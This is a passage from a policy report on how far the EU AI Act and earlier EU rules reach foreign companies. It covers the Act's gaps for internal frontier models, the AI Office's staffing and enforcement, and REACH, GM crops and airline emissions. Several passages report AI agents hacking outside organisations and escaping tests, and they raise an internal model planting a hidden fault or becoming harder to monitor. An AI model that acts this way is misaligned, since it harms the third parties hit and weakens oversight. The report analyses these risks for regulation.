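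Pistillo suggests a way round this. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, and a company might send the results of its automated research to colleagues in Europe. But that clause mentions only systems, and using a system's output in the EU does not put the system into service there, which recital 97 requires before the model counts as being on the market. The duties for an internal coding system itself are also much lighter than those for a model with systemic risk.

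Recital 97 is a weak legal basis. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but doesn't let them override those articles. In Article 2, legislators applied the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models they mentioned only placing them on the market.

The recital also makes an exception to the model duties when a company uses its model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that schedules meetings would qualify. It's harder to say whether a model that writes much of its successor's code is essential to providing that successor. The company could argue that it isn't, because current customers would notice nothing if the internal model disappeared. But the recital adds that models with systemic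 risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests that legislators did not want the exception to cover the most dangerous models. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

The definition in Article 3(63) may be the biggest obstacle. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A model that builds its successor is being used for development, and a model that the company never sells always remains at the pre-market stage. Supporters can answer that "before" implies a later release, so the exception covers prototypes but not permanent internal tools. They can add that recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. Both readings are plausible, so a company could reasonably argue in court for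 the one that gives it fewer duties.

### Models that escape from a test

The Commission has begun to test these limits. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. An Anthropic model gained access to three of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". It also quotes a Commission official, who answered, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

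The comparison supports having such a rule but does little to show that the Act contains one. The Act depends on someone supplying a model, and OpenAI's failure to contain its research model did not amount to supplying it to Hugging Face. The exception for tests in real-world conditions does not fit well either, since it concerns tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model is a version of one already on sale. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), which argues that the definitions leave a structural gap, notes that developers rarely train a frontier model from scratch and usually improve an existing one through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Under the Commission's guidelines, versions that come from the same pre-training run belong to the same model. A company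 could then have duties for an internal version because another version is on the European market, even if nobody outside the company has used the internal one. The Code supports this reading, since a model report must describe versions that the company uses as well as those it sells.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's later conduct does not clarify which incidents must be reported. It filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the event met the legal threshold. But it filed no formal report about a security incident called RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

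### A model sold in Europe

An American developer that trains a model above the computing threshold and offers it to European customers must meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. These duties cover the model's development, wherever the developer trained it.

Whether the AI Office can act before a model is released remains disputed. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The research exemption makes that doubtful for an entirely new model, unless the developer agrees. The difficulty largely disappears after release, because the Office can then ask what the developer did during training and judge whether it assessed the risks properly.

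The Office has already asked developers about work inside the laboratory. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests, sent in August 2026, went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Huxiu reports more than thirty recipients. A developer with European customers has a strong reason to answer, and its answers may describe safeguards that also protect its unreleased models.

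### A model sold everywhere but Europe

Now suppose the developer sells the model in America and Asia but blocks European customers. It has not placed the model on the EU market, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply. The model may be just as capable as the one in the previous case, and just as dangerous to Europeans if someone steals it.

If a software company builds the model into a tool for German customers, the developer counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the software company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The software company probably knows little about how the developer trained the model, so it would struggle to write the required documentation and might drop the tool or choose another model.

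A system's output can also reach Europe without any sale there. Slaughter and May gives the example of someone generating content with AI in the United States, India or China, which another person then shares on social media in the EU. This could bring the system's provider under the Act. The Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own, but it's unclear what a provider must do to benefit from this. A ban in the terms of use may not suffice. The clause covers systems, not models, so it might require a provider to mark its images as AI-generated, but not to test whether the underlying model could help with biological weapons.

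The AI Office could ask the German customers or the software company which model the tool uses, and it could check whether the developer's block on Europeans works. It could not order the developer to withdraw a model from a market where it isn't sold, and the AI Office would have no clear basis for demanding changes to the American version.

### A model used only to build its successor

The hardest case is a company in San Francisco that trains a model it never intends to sell. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps train the next model, and only employees in the United States can use it. If the model comes from a new pre-training run, none of the EU's model duties clearly applies. The arguments about recital 97 and internal processes don't change the fact that the company is outside the EU and the system isn't used there.

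The case for coverage would be stronger in two situations. If engineers in Dublin used the model every day, the company would arguably have put a system into service in the EU. If the model shared a pre-training run with one on sale in Europe, the company might owe duties for both because they could count as versions of one model. Developers can easily avoid the first situation, but avoiding the second would mean paying for a separate training run.

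The AI Office could learn about the internal model when that model's successor goes on sale in Europe. A signatory's report on the successor must give some account of how other AI contributed to its development, and the Office could ask follow-up questions. If the internal model had introduced a hidden fault into the successor, the successor's provider would be responsible for finding it. But the internal model would have finished its work by then, so this would do little about the risk that it escaped or someone stole it before the sale.

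The Office could also ask the company about the internal model. According to Huxiu, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. But the company could contest the request by arguing that it is not the provider of that model. EU officials have no right to enter an American laboratory to check. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. That would need the companies' consent or a new legal arrangement.

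American states can regulate this work more directly because it happens on their territory. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and report on them every quarter. Huxiu notes that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that explicitly covers development and requires annual outside audits, though under both laws the main public disclosures are still due when a company deploys a new model.

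## Enforcement and consistency over time

Premise 4 of the argument for global spread is that the EU enforces its rules, which requires what Bradford calls regulatory capacity. In this report, capacity means the legal power to demand information and punish violations, staff who understand the product, and the political will to keep a rule in place. Bradford treats political will mainly as a condition for adopting strict rules, but a government can adopt a strict rule and then postpone it when companies complain about the cost.

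### Why companies wait

A company pays for a redesign once and benefits for as long as the rule lasts. Ignoring interest, the redesign is worthwhile if

*p* × *S* × *T* > *K*

where *K* is the cost of the redesign, *p* is the yearly chance that the regulator catches a company that has not complied, *S* is what the company then loses, and *T* is the number of years it expects the rule to last. If the rule has the same chance *r* of surviving each year, *T* is 1/(1 − *r*).

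Vigorous enforcement can make up for some doubt about a rule's future. Suppose a redesign to comply with a rule costs €30 million, being caught violating it would cost €100 million, and the regulator catches one violator in ten each year. If the rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the company expects it to last ten years, so the redesign avoids an expected loss of €100 million and is worthwhile. If the chance is only 60 per cent, the rule should last two and a half years and the avoided loss falls to €25 million, so the company should wait. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the avoided loss to €50 million and make the redesign worthwhile again.

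A company that doubts a rule will last can also comply in a way that is easy to undo. An AI developer might filter answers for European users instead of retraining its model, since it can switch the filter off if the EU drops the rule. Changes made after training, like this one, are also the easiest to confine to Europe. Doubt about a rule's future can therefore stop it from spreading, even when every company obeys it in Europe.

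Companies can also act before a rule exists because they expect it. In December 2022 the American manufacturer 3M said it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025, citing the trend in regulation. Five European governments formally proposed a broad PFAS restriction a few weeks later. 3M also faced thousands of American lawsuits over PFAS in drinking water, so the expected European rule was at most one reason among several.

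### What the chemicals agency checked

ECHA, the chemicals agency in Helsinki, has about 600 staff and spends more than €100 million a year. By the last registration deadline in 2018, some 13,600 companies had registered about 21,500 substances, far more than the agency could examine closely. ECHA can reject an incomplete file and order a company to supply missing data, but it cannot fine anyone. National authorities carry out the inspections and set the penalties, which vary widely.

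Many of the files were poor. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported on about 1,800 files for substances made or imported in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. It found that 58 per cent failed to meet the data requirements for at least one of the properties it examined. In 2018 ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked in depth. ECHA's figure overstates the problem because the agency picked files it already suspected, but the German figure is harder to dismiss. A company with a deficient file usually kept its registration and went on selling the substance while it argued with the agency or commissioned new studies.

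The EU responded by checking more files. The original law required ECHA to examine at least 5 per cent of the files in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised this minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 21 per cent of all full registrations since 2009.

REACH was much better at getting companies to register chemicals than at getting them to submit good data. Importers helped enforce registration because anyone who imports an unregistered solvent breaks the law, so a European importer has good reason to ask its foreign supplier for proof of registration before ordering. The importer has no comparable way to judge the toxicity studies in the file. RoHS is easier to enforce than either requirement, because an inspector can detect lead in solder with a handheld X-ray device. This may be one reason the evidence that RoHS changed products is stronger than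 the evidence that REACH did.

REACH has also lasted. Its candidate list of very dangerous substances grew from 15 entries in October 2008 to 253 in February 2026. The EU kept all three registration deadlines set in the law (2010, 2013 and 2018). A company that had put off registering in the hope of a repeal would have lost its European sales.

The Commission has found it harder to make REACH stricter. In October 2020 it announced a revision, planned for 2022, that would have required companies to register some polymers and banned more groups of dangerous substances from consumer products. It then postponed the proposal several times and began to present it as a simplification of the law. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the assessment for the revision. At the start of 2026 the Commission had still not made a formal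 proposal and was about three years behind its original schedule.

These delays give a polymer manufacturer good reason to put off new safety studies. They matter much less to a company whose solvent already needs registration, because the existing duties continued throughout. ECHA kept adding substances to its candidate list in 2026 and backed the PFAS restriction that November. A stalled plan to extend a rule is therefore weak evidence that the EU will abandon the rule itself.

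### GM votes that settled nothing

The EU had ample legal power over GM crops, and EFSA, its food safety authority, had scientists to assess them. But the member states disagreed about whether farmers should grow GM crops at all. Under the current voting rules, approval requires at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Rejection requires the same majority. If governments representing 40 per cent of the population vote in favour, those representing 35 per cent vote against and the rest abstain, the proposal is neither approved nor rejected. The governments vote again in an appeal committee, and if they deadlock there too, the Commission decides.

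Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 for EU approval to cultivate its insect-resistant maize 1507. EFSA repeatedly assessed it favourably. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When ministers considered it in February 2014, 19 governments opposed approval and only five supported it, but the opponents fell short of the weighted majority then needed to reject it, partly because Germany abstained. The Commission could have approved the maize but never did.

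In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make one decision on growing GM crops for all its members. A new directive let a government ask a company to exclude its territory from an authorisation. If the company refused, the government could ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as these did not contradict EFSA's environmental assessment. By that October, 17 member states had opted out for their whole territory, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, as had four regions in Belgium and the United Kingdom. The Commission also proposed letting governments ban the use of imported GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected this by a large majority the same month.

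The restriction on growing GM crops has lasted longer than REACH, yet it gave seed companies no reason to redesign their crops. Under REACH, a chemical company that submits a complete file can normally sell its substance, but Pioneer won a favourable opinion from EFSA's scientists, waited more than twelve years and still could not sell its seed. Durability and enforcement lead companies to adapt only if adapting gets them into the market. Otherwise they leave, as Monsanto did. The response of seed companies to import rules supports this explanation. They were willing to delay a launch while they waited for import approval, which the Commission usually granted even though member states deadlocked on those applications too.

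### Strong powers and a small staff

The Commission has stronger enforcement powers over AI developers than ECHA has over chemical companies, because it can impose fines itself. According to Stan, it can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August 2026. The procedure covers the technical means by which developers give access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and a company's right to answer preliminary findings before any fine.

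Until August 2026, the Commission depended on the companies' cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts OpenAI's offer with the pressure on Anthropic over Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. A spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers began.

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ, partly because they cover different units. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing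 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the two units responsible for enforcement, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

The Commission plans to add about 40 contract posts to these two units in 2027. According to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on the next budget and come with one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of people able to test a model will grow by fewer than 40. If all the posts are filled, the two units will have about 111 staff. A member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act argued in European Business Review that the units should have more than 200.

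Recruitment is difficult too. Candidates must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of these experts move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may have undocumented information.

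The AI Office has more enforcement staff per company than ECHA, but the products it oversees change faster. Its two enforcement units have about two people for each of the just over thirty developers it has sent questions to, whereas ECHA has one for every 23 companies that had registered by 2018. However, a leading AI developer may release a new model every few months, whereas a solvent's toxicity doesn't change. The two units also enforce other parts of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. It notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff, as well as years of experience in enforcing competition law.

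ECHA's experience suggests that the quality of the information will be the biggest problem. A developer's report on its own model resembles a registration file, because the company carries out the tests and chooses how to describe them. In November 2026 three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about, for instance, computing power and test results. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asks the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The groups are right about verification, because more than half of the high-volume chemical files that German officials examined were deficient, although the companies knew that ECHA might check them.

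### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office moved quickly despite its size. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Lawfare had raised the question of whether the Office would use such requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. The Office sent more than thirty in its first month,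 which suggests routine use.

The Office has put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew. The Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting. In October, the Office sent both companies formal requests about the incidents.

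The Commission asked more questions in November. According to Uuk's newsletter, which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question could matter most for global spread, because if a developer had to change how a model reasons so that people could monitor it, it would have to make the change in training and would probably use the same model everywhere.

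By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or formal finding against any provider of general-purpose models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even the two most serious cases had therefore not reached formal proceedings.

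An investigation could take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. At the same pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. But companies may react before any fine. Lawfare argues that platforms that might have treated the Act as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings.

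The Commission's willingness to punish is harder to judge than its speed. According to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, it fined large technology companies billions of euros in late July 2026, so it is still penalising American firms despite their government's objections. But those fines came under older laws with much more settled rules. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the companies can argue that the Act doesn't cover tests. If a court agreed, the Office would lose authority over the kind of incident that has worried it most.

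### What the EU postponed in 2026

While the Office was preparing to enforce the rules for models, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or identifying people by their faces. The postponed rules, originally due to apply from August 2026, require providers to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make sure people can oversee the system.

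| Rules | Original date | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

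The amendment therefore left frontier developers' duties as model providers in place. A developer that also sells a recruitment tool got sixteen more months to bring the tool into compliance, but its deadlines for the underlying model did not change. According to Politis, the package also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so it did not loosen every part of the Act.

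In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

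### Retreat or simplification

A company that hired staff and tested its products for August 2026 has reason to see the delay as a retreat, since a competitor that did nothing saved the money and broke no law. Both may reasonably assign a lower *r* to the next European deadline. Governments considering a similar law also have a reason to wait, since they could otherwise copy duties that the EU later removes. Besides delaying the AI Act, the EU has twice postponed its law against importing goods from deforested land. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), demands for "simplification" from industry and member states, along with pressure in trade negotiations, were reshaping the enforcement of EU digital law.

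Defenders of the delay can answer that nobody benefits from a duty that companies do not know how to meet. Without the standards, a software company would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and national authorities might have enforced the same rule in different ways or not at all. Foreign governments, especially those with few technical officials, would also have had trouble copying it. Waiting for finished standards could make the rule easier to follow and to copy. REACH gave companies more than eleven years to register the substances they handled in small quantities, and it still influenced other countries' laws.

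Legislators wrote the REACH transition into the original law and kept to it, but they changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before the duties were due to apply, after the Commission had said there would be no pause. The missing standards were a good reason for a delay, so "simplification" is probably a fairer description than "retreat". Companies are still likely to see a retreat, because the change in their favour followed a lobbying campaign and they can't tell whether the lobbying or the missing standards mattered more.

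The retreat argument is weaker for frontier developers. Companies that asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models did not get one, and both the duties and the Commission's powers took effect on the dates in the Act. A developer that had ignored the rules in the hope of a delay would have been unprepared for the AI Office's questions in August 2026. For makers of recruitment or exam software, the strength of the argument depends on whether the EU keeps the December 2027 deadline. If the EU postpones it too, companies that prepared on time will have spent money preparing for two deadlines that were both postponed.

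## Opposition from rival powers

Foreign governments may fight the EU's rules even if it keeps its deadlines. Premise 5 of the argument for global spread is that no rival power blocks the rule. The United States opposed European rules on both chemicals and GM crops, with very different results. In a third dispute, over airline emissions, foreign governments went further and told their own companies not to comply.

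### What Drezner and Bradford predict

In Drezner's theory, EU rules spread when the other large economies accept them or do not care enough to oppose them. When those economies resist, rival standards form. Resistance is strongest where the people who would lose from a rule, such as farmers, cannot easily move to other work. If such groups are strong on both sides, no compromise would suit both governments better than keeping their own rules.

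A great power that loses in one international body can also take the issue to another. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Drezner gives the example of patented medicines. After poor countries won a public-health exception at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, the United States negotiated stricter patent rules in separate trade deals. Disagreement may also produce what Drezner calls "sham standards". According to Bach's (2007) review of Drezner's book *All Politics Is Global*, these are agreements that please voters but are too vague to enforce.

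Bradford gives foreign governments a smaller role because exporters may follow a European rule even while their governments protest. A related objection, from a 2007 reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound, is that he "badly overstates his case" by dismissing companies, campaign groups and smaller states.

Bradford's account predicts that chemical producers would comply with REACH regardless of the US government's position, while Drezner's predicts that determined American opposition would split the world into two camps. Drezner predicts the same split over GM crops, but Bradford expects growers to plant only EU-approved varieties wherever they cannot keep them separate from unapproved ones.

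### The American campaign against REACH

In December 1998 Vice President Al Gore wrote that the Commerce and State Departments should not discourage other countries from restricting phthalates, a group of plastic softeners. The George W. Bush administration, by contrast, campaigned against REACH. *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, reconstructs that campaign from internal emails, cables and memos. The staff worked for the Democrats, so they had a political interest in embarrassing the administration, but much of their evidence is in the administration's own words.

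In March 2002 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told 36 diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise objections to REACH with their host governments. He warned in a cable that $8.8 billion of products were at risk of bans or severe restrictions. The figure came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the main industry association, which had assumed that the EU could ban imports of computers and other goods.

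A year later an American trade official asked the chemical industry and the chipmaker Intel to draw up "themes" for the government to use. They produced eleven, and Powell included them all in his next cable, which went to posts in the EU that April. Officials and lobbyists also chose six member states to target and divided up the work, with Intel's representative coordinating comments from Ireland. In Thailand, American officials encouraged Asian and Pacific governments to complain to Brussels.

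The campaign had some success. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission with concerns about the cost to industry. The formal proposal that October exempted polymers from registration and relaxed the duties for finished goods, as the Americans had asked. The American Chemistry Council took credit for "significant concessions", but it had an interest in impressing its members, and European chemical companies had lobbied for similar changes. Pasquier reports that many Europeans thought the heavy-handed American lobbying had backfired.

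The United States also raised REACH in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade. In March 2003, countries including Canada, Japan, South Korea, China and Brazil supported its criticisms, and Chile worried about its own copper exports. The EU let foreign governments comment on the draft online and kept accepting comments after the deadline. By 2004, Pasquier found, the complaints had become more resigned, and other countries were asking for changes to particular provisions. The United States never proposed a detailed alternative or brought a formal WTO case.

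This case fits Drezner's theory poorly. Chemical plants are hard to move, and the American industry had the government's full support, yet no rival bloc formed. Drezner was right that the United States would keep a different law, but Washington did not persuade other countries to adopt that law instead of European ideas. Pasquier attributes this to the EU's political strategy, including its patience in the WTO committee. He also notes that adjusting to REACH did not cost major producers enough to drive them out of Europe or make them push Washington to promote a laxer model abroad.

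The low cost probably mattered more than the diplomacy, because it gave companies little reason to prolong the fight after the law passed. The American campaign may even have helped REACH spread, because the exemption for polymers made the law cheaper to follow.

### What the WTO panel decided on GM crops

The United States brought a formal case over GM crops, together with Canada and Argentina, in May 2003. It also looked for allies, as Drezner's theory predicts. Egypt agreed to join the complaint but withdrew within weeks, and American officials then lost interest in a free-trade agreement with Egypt.

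The panel's report, published in September 2006, found that the EU had in practice suspended approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. WTO members must complete their approval procedures without "undue delay", and the panel found such delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against nine bans by six member states. Governments may restrict a product provisionally when there is too little scientific evidence to assess its risks, but the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops. The bans therefore had to be based on a proper risk assessment, and the panel found that none of them was.

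The EU lost the case because it took unreasonably long to complete its own approval procedure, so it could obey the ruling and keep the procedure. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, whether they were equivalent to conventional ones, or whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale. It also left open whether the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law, and it declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, which none of the three complaining countries had ratified.

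Little changed after the panel's ruling. The EU did not appeal, and because it had resumed approvals in 2004, the panel recommended no further action on the general halt. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but it then suspended its request. Several national bans continued, and the 2015 directive gave governments a new legal basis for them.

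### Why farmers could resist and chemical companies could not

The United States failed to make the EU abandon its rules on either GM crops or chemicals. The rules' influence abroad differed because most GM growers had other buyers, while a chemical company that ignored REACH would have lost its European customers without gaining a better product to sell elsewhere.

Other governments also had an alternative to the EU's approach to GM crops. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were already growing these crops profitably under their countries' laws, and another country could adopt a similar system without building a market first. On chemicals, American officials mostly offered criticism, voluntary testing and talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These would have been of little use to a health ministry that wanted data on the substances in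 products sold in its country.

Drezner's theory therefore needs a narrower condition than great-power opposition. A rival standard forms when the opponents can already produce profitably without European buyers. Bradford's account explains the companies' response to REACH better, but it understates how easily most GM growers could keep the technology.

### The EU retreats on airline emissions

American airlines challenged an EU rule that required emission permits for the whole of every flight into or out of EU airports. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule in December 2011, and it took effect in January 2012.

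Compliance was cheap for airlines, which received most of their permits free. China's airline association estimated that it would cost its members about 800 million yuan (some €100 million) in the first year. As Bradford's account predicts, most airlines began to comply. By May 2012 only ten, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to report the required emissions data.

Foreign governments did not accept that the EU could charge for emissions over their territory or the open sea, and China and India argued that developing countries should not bear the same climate duties as rich ones. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part in the scheme without official approval. The US Congress passed a bipartisan bill that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply, and President Barack Obama signed it that November. According to Airbus, China was also holding up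 more than $10 billion of the company's aircraft orders. Airbus and several European airlines then asked European leaders to find a compromise.

On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, before airlines had handed over any permits for them. The rule still covered flights within Europe, including those operated by foreign airlines. The Commission said it was giving the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, time to agree on a global system. The agency agreed on one in 2016, but that system lets airlines buy credits to offset growth in their emissions and is much weaker than the European rule. The EU kept extending the suspension.

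| | REACH | GM crops | Airline emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What foreign governments did | Lobbied and complained at the WTO | Won a WTO case | Forbade airlines to comply, or took the power to, and put pressure on Airbus |
| Cost of complying | Low for most exporters | High, because growers had to give up varieties they preferred | Low |
| Could producers do without Europe? | Only at a loss | Mostly | No |
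| What the EU did | Softened the draft, then enforced it | Kept its approval system | Suspended the rule for long-haul flights |

The airline case fits neither theory well. Bradford is right about how companies respond when governments don't intervene, but a government can order its companies not to comply. Drezner is right that great powers can stop a European rule, but he expects fierce resistance where adjustment is expensive, and here it was cheap. The opponents succeeded because they could hurt a European company with influence over European governments, and they had not tried anything comparable against REACH.

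### American pressure on EU digital rules

The AI Act raises a similar complaint about territory, since it holds an American developer responsible for how it built a model in California. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) makes the usual economic argument that American companies bear most of the compliance costs and possible fines because they are Europe's main suppliers of AI, and that this burden could discourage investment and help China catch up. The first claim is stronger than the second, since the present duties cost a leading developer little.

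The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since it took office in 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris that February. Before the Code of Practice was published, American officials pressed the Commission to drop it. In August 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act (DSA), much as Powell had done with REACH.

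The threats have been more serious this time. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that it named the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French AI developer Mistral. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

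The main US legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) recommends investigating the Digital Markets Act (DMA) if that spring's talks between the US and the EU fail. In July 2026, members of Congress asked Trump to investigate both the DMA and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

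Days later the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The administration had apparently not opened the investigation by early December. In November the USTR did propose a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods under Section 301, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*), but it based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity, not on digital rules (USTR, 2026).

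These measures matter for enforcement of the AI Act because the Commission has to weigh a fine on an AI developer against the risk of a tariff, though none was aimed mainly at the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade did not fall, each extra percentage point of tariff would raise some €5 billion a year, partly paid by American buyers. That is more than ten times the largest fine OpenAI could have faced in 2026.

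American regulators can also pressure a company that applies a European rule to Americans. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about European and British internet laws. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy a foreign government. He mentioned companies that might use one policy everywhere for simplicity.

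Ferguson's warning targets the Brussels effect because it leaves companies free to comply in Europe but makes it riskier to offer a single version of a product worldwide. The warning concerned speech and privacy, so it should not affect better protection against model theft. A developer would have more reason to worry if it filtered political persuasion worldwide to meet the Code's requirements on harmful manipulation.

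The administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to CEPA, a think tank. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, and states have continued to pass new ones. If the federal government did override state AI laws without replacing them, the gap between EU and American requirements would grow, and developers would lose one reason to prepare the same documents for both markets.

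### China's own AI rules

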